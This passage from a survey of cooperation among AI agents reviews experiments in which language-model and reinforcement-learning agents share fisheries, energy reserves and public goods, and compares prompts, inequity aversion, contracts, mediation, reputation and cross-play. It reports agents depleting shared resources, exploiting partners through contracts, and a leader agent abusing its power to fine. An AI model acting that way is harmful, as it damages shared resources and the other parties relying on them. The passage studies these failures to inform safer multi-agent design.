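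Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This applies universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" Average survival time rose by four months, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons. With Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3-70B agents, the fishery had collapsed in the first month of every run, but with the added sentence it survived every run. Curvo and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o-mini, whose agents increased their catch from 20 tons each to the maximum of 120.

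The sentence raises a moral question but also includes the safe limit. In the pollution setting, for example, the limit is 10 widgets per owner, which is exactly an owner's sustainable share when the river is clean. An agent can stay within this limit without thinking about what everyone else might do. To find out which part matters, researchers would have to give some agents only the number and others only the question.

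### Miscalculation, distrust and self-interest

An agent may over-harvest because it miscalculates how much harvesting the resource can sustain, because it expects the others to take too much, or because it prefers its own immediate gain. The cause matters to a designer because giving the agent a calculator would help with miscalculation but not with selfishness.

Selfishness alone explains overfishing less well than it seems to. Suppose four agents always take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the fifth agent must cut its next catch to 8 tons for the lake to refill, losing 2 tons next month in return for 1 extra ton now. A selfish agent should therefore take 10 tons, unless it values a ton next month at less than half a ton now. Taking more can benefit the agent if the others reduce their catches to repair the damage, because they then share the loss,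 as in the marginal-cost argument.

An agent's expectations about the others can have a much stronger effect. If it expects the other four to ask for 25 tons each, it has reason to think the lake will be empty whatever it does, and it might as well take what it can. A first-month collapse is therefore not good evidence that the agents are selfish.

Piatti and colleagues tested the agents' arithmetic separately from their behaviour. Some questions asked for the largest catch that would keep the stock steady, with or without a reminder to assume that everyone catches the same amount. Others asked only how much the agent would take. There were 150 questions of each type, and the table shows the percentage of correct or sustainable answers for the fishery.

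| Model | Finds the limit, with reminder | Finds the limit, no reminder | Chooses a sustainable catch | Fishery runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98 | 71 | 35 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 100 | 53 | 100 |

Models that were better at finding the sustainable limit generally survived longer, and Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to foresee the long-term effects of greedy choices. That explanation fits Claude 3 Haiku, which could rarely find the limit, but not Llama-3-70B, which could usually find it yet almost never chose a catch within it. The universalisation prompt helped both models sustain the fishery. It may have given Haiku the limit it couldn't calculate and reminded Llama to apply the limit when choosing its catch.

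The test can't show whether Llama over-harvested out of distrust or self-interest. Piatti and colleagues describe the version without the reminder as a test of beliefs about other agents, but they still ask the agent only for the limit. A direct test would have each agent forecast the others' catches before choosing its own, much as Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move.

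Piatti and colleagues varied self-interest directly. They let four GPT-4o agents establish a routine for three months, then added a newcomer whose prompt said that it wanted money and didn't care whether any fish remained. Survival across the three settings fell from 53% to 33%, although the fishery always survived. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. One openly selfish agent can therefore cause a collapse, but this doesn't show that selfishness caused the collapses in groups without one.

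Curvo and colleagues changed the story instead. Their agents shared a house and had to remove trash before the house became unliveable. The researchers describe this task as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, which had emptied the lake within two months, lasted all twelve months in the house. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they hadn't done in the fishery. A general inability to do the arithmetic or a fixed preference for selfish choices would have caused failures in both settings, so part of the problem must lie in what the models associate with fishing and with housework.

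### An energy reserve that could have lasted

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents achieved with what they could have achieved. Four agents each manage a household, and the households share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kWh a night and can cover 7.25 kWh from its own daytime surplus, so together they are 11 kWh short. Each agent can draw on the reserve, contribute to it, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Any demand still unmet requires expensive backup power.

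If the reserve holds S and its capacity is K, it regrows each day by

rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. The reserve started at that level, with 30 of a possible 60 kWh, and the researchers varied r to make energy plentiful or scarce.

Each group consisted of four copies of either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. The agents played 24 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and could neither talk nor see each other's withdrawals. Each agent was prompted to keep its own household supplied, and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the rounds and ten runs. A value of 0 means it never fell below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

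| Fastest possible regrowth, against demand of 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 groups effectively emptied the reserve. They needed more than 90% of their backup power in the second half of the run, so the shortage affected the same agents whose earlier use had caused it.

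They could have avoided this with small cuts. Demand exceeded regrowth by only 1.83 kWh, so the reserve would have held roughly steady if each household had used about half a kilowatt-hour less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed this by computing the best single policy for all four households, which kept the reserve at least half full.

They also computed what would happen if each household cared only about its own supply. Selfish households preserved the reserve too when the discount factor was 0.95, but at 0.90 they ran it down about as far as Grok did, with a shortfall of 0.582. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but they don't claim that the models actually discount the future at any particular rate.

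Impatience fits some results better than others. In a further test with faster regrowth and higher demand, selfish households with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a shortfall of only 0.19, but the models' shortfalls were between 0.63 and 0.72. The calculations also limit households to drawing, contributing and switching off fixed proportions, and depend on the assumed cost of backup power. They are good evidence that the depletion was avoidable but weak evidence about its cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, misunderstanding regrowth or failing to coordinate could have caused it.

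More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest condition from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that the model had been planning badly. The same change did not help GPT or Grok.

### Instructed selfishness in large groups

Users may tell their agents whose interests to serve, so researchers can deliberately vary the agents' preferences. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts called for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The 9,216 programs could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models.

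In one of the games, n players share a common-pool resource for 20 rounds. A restrained player takes 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy one takes 1/n. If all are restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if all are greedy, nothing remains after one round. Starting from a full stock, one greedy player reduces the next round's stock to 84% of capacity in a group of four but only to 99% in a group of 64, so each player in the larger group has less reason to hold back.

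Willis and colleagues scored each group's total payoff from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50% even when every program came from a collective prompt. That failure must come from the strategies Gemini wrote, since none of those programs had selfish instructions. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well at every group size.

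The researchers then simulated 512 users who could switch to the model and attitude of someone who had earned more. The common-pool score settled at 91% when agents played in groups of four, but at 15% in groups of 64, where about four-fifths of users had chosen selfish prompts. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents by chance, and their high earnings encourage others to copy them, but this almost never happens in a group of 64. Selfishness can therefore spread through users' choices even if the models themselves have no selfish tendency. The simulation leaves out communication and the cost of switching, and Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

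### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Agents may also cooperate out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested for this in 3,950 plays of a collective-risk game, which involves a shared danger instead of a renewable stock. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

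If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above 1/2. When p is zero, every contribution is wasted.

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. The table shows average contributions with no risk, and how they changed when the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered.

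| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, neither concern for the group nor any belief about the other players can justify contributing. Four of the five models contributed anyway with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt stated a selfish goal, Claude and Gemini mostly stopped contributing at zero risk, but they still contributed the full 20 units at a risk of only 10%. Extreme caution could explain that choice. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

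Miscalculation doesn't explain the pattern well either. Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately whether it paid better to contribute and reach the target or to keep everything and miss it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed.

The researchers placed one agent at a time with five scripted players to control how its partners behaved. When the scripted players never contributed, Qwen still put in an average of 12 units and Grok 11 after the target had become unreachable. Distrust would have made them stop. They may not have noticed that the game was lost, since the prompt showed every past contribution but not the running total.

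Most of these models seem to contribute an equal share by default. That tendency may also help in the GovSim fishery, where dividing the safe catch equally is the right answer. In the energy experiment, the prompt gave each household a need to meet, and meeting those needs in full drained the reserve.

### How prompts and training compare

Adding a single sentence to a language model's prompt can change its behaviour in the first month of a run, whereas the Q-learners in the adapted fishery conserved the stock only after Bharadwaj and colleagues replaced the learning rule and retrained every agent. But learners respond to the rewards they receive, so if contributing brings no benefit, further training should eventually teach them to stop. A language model with fixed weights may keep contributing as usual, although further training can remove cooperative habits, as it did in Piche and colleagues'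 experiments.

The effects of prompts also change easily with the setting and the wording. With the universalisation sentence in the prompt, Llama-3-70B agents sustained the resource in every run of the fishery and pollution settings, but in no run of the pasture setting. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 units to 35. Its groups then reached the target but wasted much of what they contributed.

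A change of partners can also undo a good result. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups with one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round until the last round, when it contributed nothing. If the five Gemini agents contribute exactly 20 units each, Qwen's 18 units bring the total to 118, just short of the target. Claude's groups could make up the same shortfall because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary.

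The fishery leaves more room for recovery. GPT-4o-mini agents tend to take about 20 tons in the first month, before any discussion. If DeepSeek-V3 agents take 10 each, one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group of five reduces the next month's stock to 80 tons, two reduce it to 60, and three to 40. In Curvo and colleagues' experiments, groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent always survived, because the DeepSeek agents persuaded it to take less and cut their own catches when necessary. Only one run in three survived with two GPT-4o-mini agents, and none survived with three. When the other four agents were GPT-4-turbo, they could not make up for even one GPT-4o-mini agent.

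## Rewards, contracts and sanctions that make cooperation pay

Language-model agents that cooperate out of habit may stop when someone rewords the prompt or brings in a different partner. To make cooperation more dependable, a designer can try changing the game's payoffs or the information that agents have about each other, as the methods below do. Opponent shaping changes how agents learn, and the universalisation prompt changes what they consider, but both leave the payoffs unchanged.

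In the standard game, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 1, and a complete cure has to remove both.

### Agents that dislike unequal outcomes

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed what the agents value. They borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for human behaviour. If N agents receive rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i's utility is

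Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α penalises an agent for being behind others, and β penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the two penalties to envy and guilt.

In the standard game, a player that defects on a cooperator gets 4 while its partner gets 0, so its utility is 4 − 4β. This is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if β is above 1/4. That removes the greed motive for defecting but not the fear motive, because a player whose partner defects gets 0 at best by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The game is then a Stag Hunt. With β = 0.3 and α = 0, a player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more than 5/6 likely to do the same. An aversion to being behind raises this threshold, because it lowers the lone cooperator's utility to −4α. At α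 = 0.5, the threshold is 15/16.

Hughes and colleagues tested the idea with groups of five policy-gradient learners in two games. Harvest closely resembles the Commons Game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean. In both games, agents can also fire a beam, which here fines the target 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fires it.

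Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The best value of β was 0.05, which isn't comparable with the threshold of 1/4 because an apple counts towards the penalty on every step until it fades. If the totals lost 5% per step, a one-apple lead would eventually add up to a penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. The two kinds of aversion helped in different places:

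- In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead worked well when all five agents had it. Two of them regularly cleaned, and the group collected many apples. Aversion to being behind did not help.
- In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only a little. Aversion to being behind helped much more, even when just one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the ones that over-harvested.

The formula gives the envious agent a private reason to give up points to fine others. With five agents and α = 5, the best value Hughes and colleagues found, each point taken off a higher-scoring agent's lead is worth 5/4 points to the envious agent. However, each successful fine takes a total of 51 points from the two agents, equal to the reward from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient" because the group lost so much reward to fines.

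The benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the inequality penalties. An agent that strips a patch of apples normally loses reward much later, when it is unlikely to connect the loss with its cause. The inequality penalty arrives while the agent is over-harvesting, so it helps the agent learn as well as changing its incentives.

The main weakness is that agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that most of the group must share the aversion for it to work. If a company deployed a selfish agent among such agents, it would collect apples without doing the cleaning. The method also requires every agent to know what the others have earned.

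### Contracts

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, leave the agents selfish and let them agree to binding transfers of reward before they play. Suppose two players in the standard game agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator 1.5 points. The payoffs become:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
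|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more than defecting, whatever the partner does. A transfer of x changes T to 4 − x and S to x, so any transfer above 1 removes both greed and fear. If both players cooperate, no points are transferred. Both gain by signing, since they would otherwise defect and get 1 each.

Haupt and colleagues proved a general version for Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. The result is stronger than the folk theorem, which does not rule out permanent defection. For agents that see only part of the state, they showed only that richer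 sets of contracts lead to higher total reward.

The theorem does not determine who gets that reward. In the standard game, a player that refuses to sign can expect 1 point, so it should accept any contract that leaves it with even slightly more than that. The proposer could therefore demand a fee and keep almost 5 of the 6 points.

The experiments covered single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a common-pool resource. Contracts reduced the dilemmas but made exploration harder, because an agent cannot judge a contract until it has learned how everyone behaves under it. Haupt and colleagues eased this problem with a training method based on multi-objective reinforcement learning.

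In the formal model, the transfer happens automatically and no agent can break a contract. In practice, someone has to observe whether a player defected and then collect the transfer. If an enforcer caught only half of all defections, a defector would lose an average of 0.75 points to the 1.5-point transfer, and defecting would again earn more than cooperating. A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but it also gives a player more to gain by falsely reporting its partner.

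### Choosing partners by their record

Agents can also make defection less rewarding by avoiding defectors. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a population of independent Q-learners that played the standard game. In each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and chose a partner, who could not refuse.

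When the researchers paired the agents at random instead, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, the population went through four phases:

1. The agents had not yet learned to choose partners well, and they all learned to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they increasingly chose partners that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents defected against partners that had defected last time, and exploitation fell sharply.
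4. Tit-for-tat spread, and after about 15,000 episodes the agents mostly cooperated.

A good record is valuable in a population like this. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that cooperated last time can earn 3 points by cooperating or 4 by defecting. If it defected last time, those payoffs fall to 0 and 1. Defecting therefore gains an agent 1 point now but loses it 3 points in its next game. Cooperators also receive more invitations, so they play more often.

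The agents had to explore by making some random moves to discover this. When they made more, they passed through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less, and when they made too few, they failed to reach the cooperative phase.

All of this depends on accurate records. The simulation showed every agent's true last move, so no agent could hide its own defection or invent one by a rival. Even a true record can mislead, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that has just punished a defector from one that has just betrayed a cooperator. The next tit-for-tat partner will defect against either.

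### Punishment among language-model agents

In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, an agent could spend one token to remove three from another. In the standard game, the same punishment would cut a lone defector's payoff from 4 to 1, below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. But the punishing cooperator's payoff would also fall, from 0 to −1, and the pair's combined payoff would drop from 4 to 0. In a larger group, each member would prefer that someone else do the punishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because enforcing cooperation is itself a contribution that agents can avoid.

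Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, examined what happens when some agents punish regardless. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B met in groups of four and split the bill for their meals, which tempted each to order the expensive dish. The prompts assigned each agent one of four strategies:

- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and the cheap one from then on.
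- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Punishers order the cheap meal and punish anyone who does not.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish those who fail to punish.

After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of a randomly chosen agent, and were more likely to do so if that agent had done better. The researchers either left the size of punishments to the model or set the target's loss at three or six times the punisher's.

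| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Size left to the model | Three times the cost | Six times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | They take over by the second meal | Punishers and moralists remain | Moralists take over |
| 3 of 8 | They take over | Moralists take over | Punishers and moralists remain |

Punishment evidently has to be severe enough, and the punishments the language model chose were too mild. Beyond that, the experiment provides little evidence about language models. Each result comes from a single run of ten meals. The agents followed their assigned strategies perfectly, so they punished because they were prompted to, and a fixed formula determined how strategies spread. The results mainly reproduce the mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that the simulation is based on.

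Agents without such instructions punish less than people do, and less effectively. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, participants gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. The ratio was 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini, below 0.1 for the other three ordinary models, and at most 0.88 for the reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B contributed slightly more than the human participants while hardly punishing, so cooperation does not always require punishment.

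Punishment can also wipe out the gains from cooperation. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, the agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round but ended up with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Since a reward costs the giver exactly what the recipient gains, punishment must account for the missing tokens.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with human groups. The option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in human groups, but it produced no gain for agents of any size tested. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, whereas deterring free-riding requires punishing those that contribute less. The punishment an agent received also had almost no relation to how much it punished others in the next round.

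### Four mechanisms compared

These experiments used different agents and games, so they cannot show which method works best. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, made a direct comparison with six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

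- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
- **Public goods**, with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other by a dollar, which drives both down to $2.
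- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, while the partner decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, but the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing if the partner keeps the money. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, each gets 4.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again with an 80% chance of each further round. Under reputation, each agent met new partners at random and saw their recent records, and a fuller version also showed the records of those partners' earlier partners. Under mediation, an agent could let a mediator with a public plan decide for it. Under contracts, the agents could agree on payments that depended on their moves. In the last two, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on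 the proposals.

Mediation can remove greed and fear without payments. For example, a mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. In the standard game, a player then never does worse by delegating. If its partner delegates, the player gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If its partner does not delegate, delegating is the same as defecting, which is already the player's best choice.

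The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four games | After users switch |
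|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used explicit reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, though less often in the public goods game. Cooperation appears lower here than in Affonso's ten-round games, but these models had a selfish goal and played only one round.

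Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the theory does not predict these large differences. But some mechanisms require more of an agent than others. Once a good contract is in force, an agent does best by cooperating even if it knows nothing about its partners. When the game is repeated instead, an agent must expect its partner to respond to its actions. With contracts, one good proposal is enough for the whole group, and in the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did.

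Reputation requires the most from agents, because each must interpret strangers' records and trust other strangers to interpret its own. Many models defected in the first round, which spoiled their records. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. The fuller record lowered cooperation in all four dilemmas, although in theory it should help, because it lets an agent distinguish a partner that punished a defector from one that betrayed a cooperator.

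Partner choice may explain why these results differ from those of Anastassacos and colleagues. Their agents could avoid defectors. Agents in *CoopEval* could not choose their partners and could respond to a defector only by defecting, which damaged their own records. Random pairing also led to defection in the earlier experiment. However, the two studies used very different agents, and nobody has yet run *CoopEval* with partner choice.

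Under contracts, transfers allowed some models to profit at others' expense. In the public goods game, Claude averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that each player gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. Claude's figure varied widely between runs. Contracts may also confuse weaker models. In a Stag Hunt that the researchers added as a check, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to cooperate under contracts but cooperated under the other mechanisms.

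The last column of the table is encouraging because competition usually favours defectors, as it did here without a mechanism. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably earned more and displaced the others. But users in the simulation could choose only among the same six models, whereas a developer could build an agent to exploit a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues leave testing such agents to future work.

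### Who enforces the rules

In *CoopEval*, the program running the game made every contract payment and carried out the mediator's plan exactly as published. Separately owned agents would need an outside party to enforce their agreements, and the rules that language models propose seem to depend on one. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed and wrote their own rules. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose, and never proposed that agents pay to punish each other.

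An automatic enforcer avoids the second-order dilemma because no agent has to give up reward to punish others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts one such design to a simulated marketplace, where one program detects violations and another imposes increasingly severe penalties.

Giving this power to one of the agents creates a different risk, that the agent will abuse it. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in a public goods game where a leader sees what everyone contributes and receives a new budget for fines each round. The leader cannot be fined, so the rules do not deter it from free-riding or from fining the wrong members.

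In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues apply these concerns to agents that share codebases, databases or computing power. They collect patterns that have shaped cooperation in fields from law to computer networking, and note that some have served coercive regimes. Besides free-riding and overuse, they warn of cascades in which one punishment provokes another, and of groups that cannot restore cooperation after a dispute. Agents therefore need to be able to understand a sanction, and the system needs a way to reverse a mistaken one.

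*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design* offers a research agenda and reports no experimental results. It proposes testing models together with the rules they operate under, while varying the resource, the mix of agents, the form of enforcement and the means of repair. Most of the experiments above varied only one or two of these at a time. They also measured success by the players' own rewards, so a contract that helped two shops keep their prices high would have counted as a success.

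## Connecting agents that were trained separately

Most of the agents described so far played with copies of themselves or with partners they had trained alongside. When a company connects a scheduling agent from one developer to a purchasing agent from another, the two agents have not trained together. Researchers therefore distinguish self-play, which pairs agents from the same training process, from cross-play, which pairs agents from different ones. A high self-play score shows only that an agent does well with partners that share its habits. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing experiment, most of the markup disappeared once they paired agents from separate training runs.

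### A cross-play table

Suppose two agents share six hours of computing time a day. Each day one of them, chosen at random, has a large job and the other has a small one. Each agent claims some hours. If the claims total six hours or less, the scheduler grants both. Otherwise it grants neither. An agent scores a point for every hour it gets.

Developer A's agents always claim 3 hours, half of the total. Developer B's agents claim according to need, with 4 hours for a large job and 2 for a small one. Two A agents each get 3 points a day. Two B agents get 4 and 2, but they swap roles at random, so each averages 3.

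When an A agent meets a B agent with a large job, they claim 3 and 4 hours and both get nothing. When the B agent has the small job, they claim 3 and 2, and an hour goes unused. The averages, with the row agent's score first, are:

| | A's agent | B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1 |
| **B's agent** | 1, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

Each agent follows a rule that many people would call fair, and each earns the best possible average payoff when paired with a copy of itself. The developers could discover the problem only by testing their agents together, and the number of such tests grows quickly with the number of developers. Ten developers have 45 cross-play pairings to check, in addition to 10 self-play pairings.

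An agent whose claim fails also can't tell whether its partner is trying to exploit it or has a different rule, and the two cases call for different responses.

### Judging a partner by its conduct

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed an agent that can play once with an unknown partner without being an easy victim. The method extends tit-for-tat to games with many steps:

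1. Before the game, the developer trains two pairs of policies in self-play. One pair maximises the players' combined reward, which gives a cooperative policy. In the other, each player maximises its own reward, which gives a defecting policy.
2. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. If its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game from the partner's actual move and from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
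3. The agent adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. It then goes back to cooperating.

For example, if the partner gained 1 point by defecting, and mutual defection earns it 0.1 points less per step than mutual cooperation, ten steps of punishment cancel the gain, and more than ten leave it worse off than if it had cooperated.

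Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in a version of the Coin Game and a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The table shows the Coin Game results in points per game.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
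| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switch according to the partner's gains | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the switching agent made cooperation the better choice for its partner. The results in Pong followed the same pattern. In the Coin Game, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a new selfish agent learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed switching agent, but learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated.

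Grim trigger did badly even with its own copy because it compared moves rather than their consequences. It would retaliate if its partner took a different but equally harmless route to a coin. The switching agent ignores such differences because they don't change anyone's reward.

The method requires the agent to have a simulator of the game and to know its partner's rewards, so that it can calculate the partner's gains. The defecting policy also has to hurt the partner enough to deter it. Lerer and Peysakhovich further assume that one agent's half of a cooperative plan works with any other agent's half, and that every such plan divides the reward in the same way. The computing example violates this last assumption. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that without it, agents would also have to agree on how to split the gains, and they leave that problem open.

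### Disagreement about what is fair

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, took up the problem. Normative disagreement occurs when agents use different principles to choose among outcomes that would benefit them both. The simplest example is a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

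| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach gives the highest total, 5 points. Meeting at Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 points instead of 1. If the players decide by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5 points. This gives the highest product (4.5, compared with 4 for either concert), a criterion that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Each choice follows a reasonable principle. Neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to defect, but two well-meaning players can still end up at different concerts and get nothing.

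Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, the opponent-shaping rule described earlier, and with a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's method that lets the developer choose what the cooperative policy maximises. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other. In the repeated concert game, different runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate. LOLA has no explicit principle of fairness, so two runs of the same program can produce agents that favour different outcomes, even if no developer intended it.

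The researchers also altered the Coin Game. Players could collect some coins only by reaching them together, which gave the highest total but favoured one player. Each player could collect other coins alone, so agents that aimed for equality let the disadvantaged player take some of those. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed completely, and 1 meant the best outcome under one of the principles. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. When the second agent also aimed to reduce inequality, the score fell to 0.12, partly because agents mistook behaviour based on another principle for defection and punished it.

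To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable principles. If the partner's conduct fits another principle on the list, the agent chooses again from the list at random, and it punishes only conduct that fits none of them. When the second player was flexible in this way, the score with a total-maximising partner was 0.69 instead of 0.12. In the concert game, pairs failed only if their lists had nothing in common.
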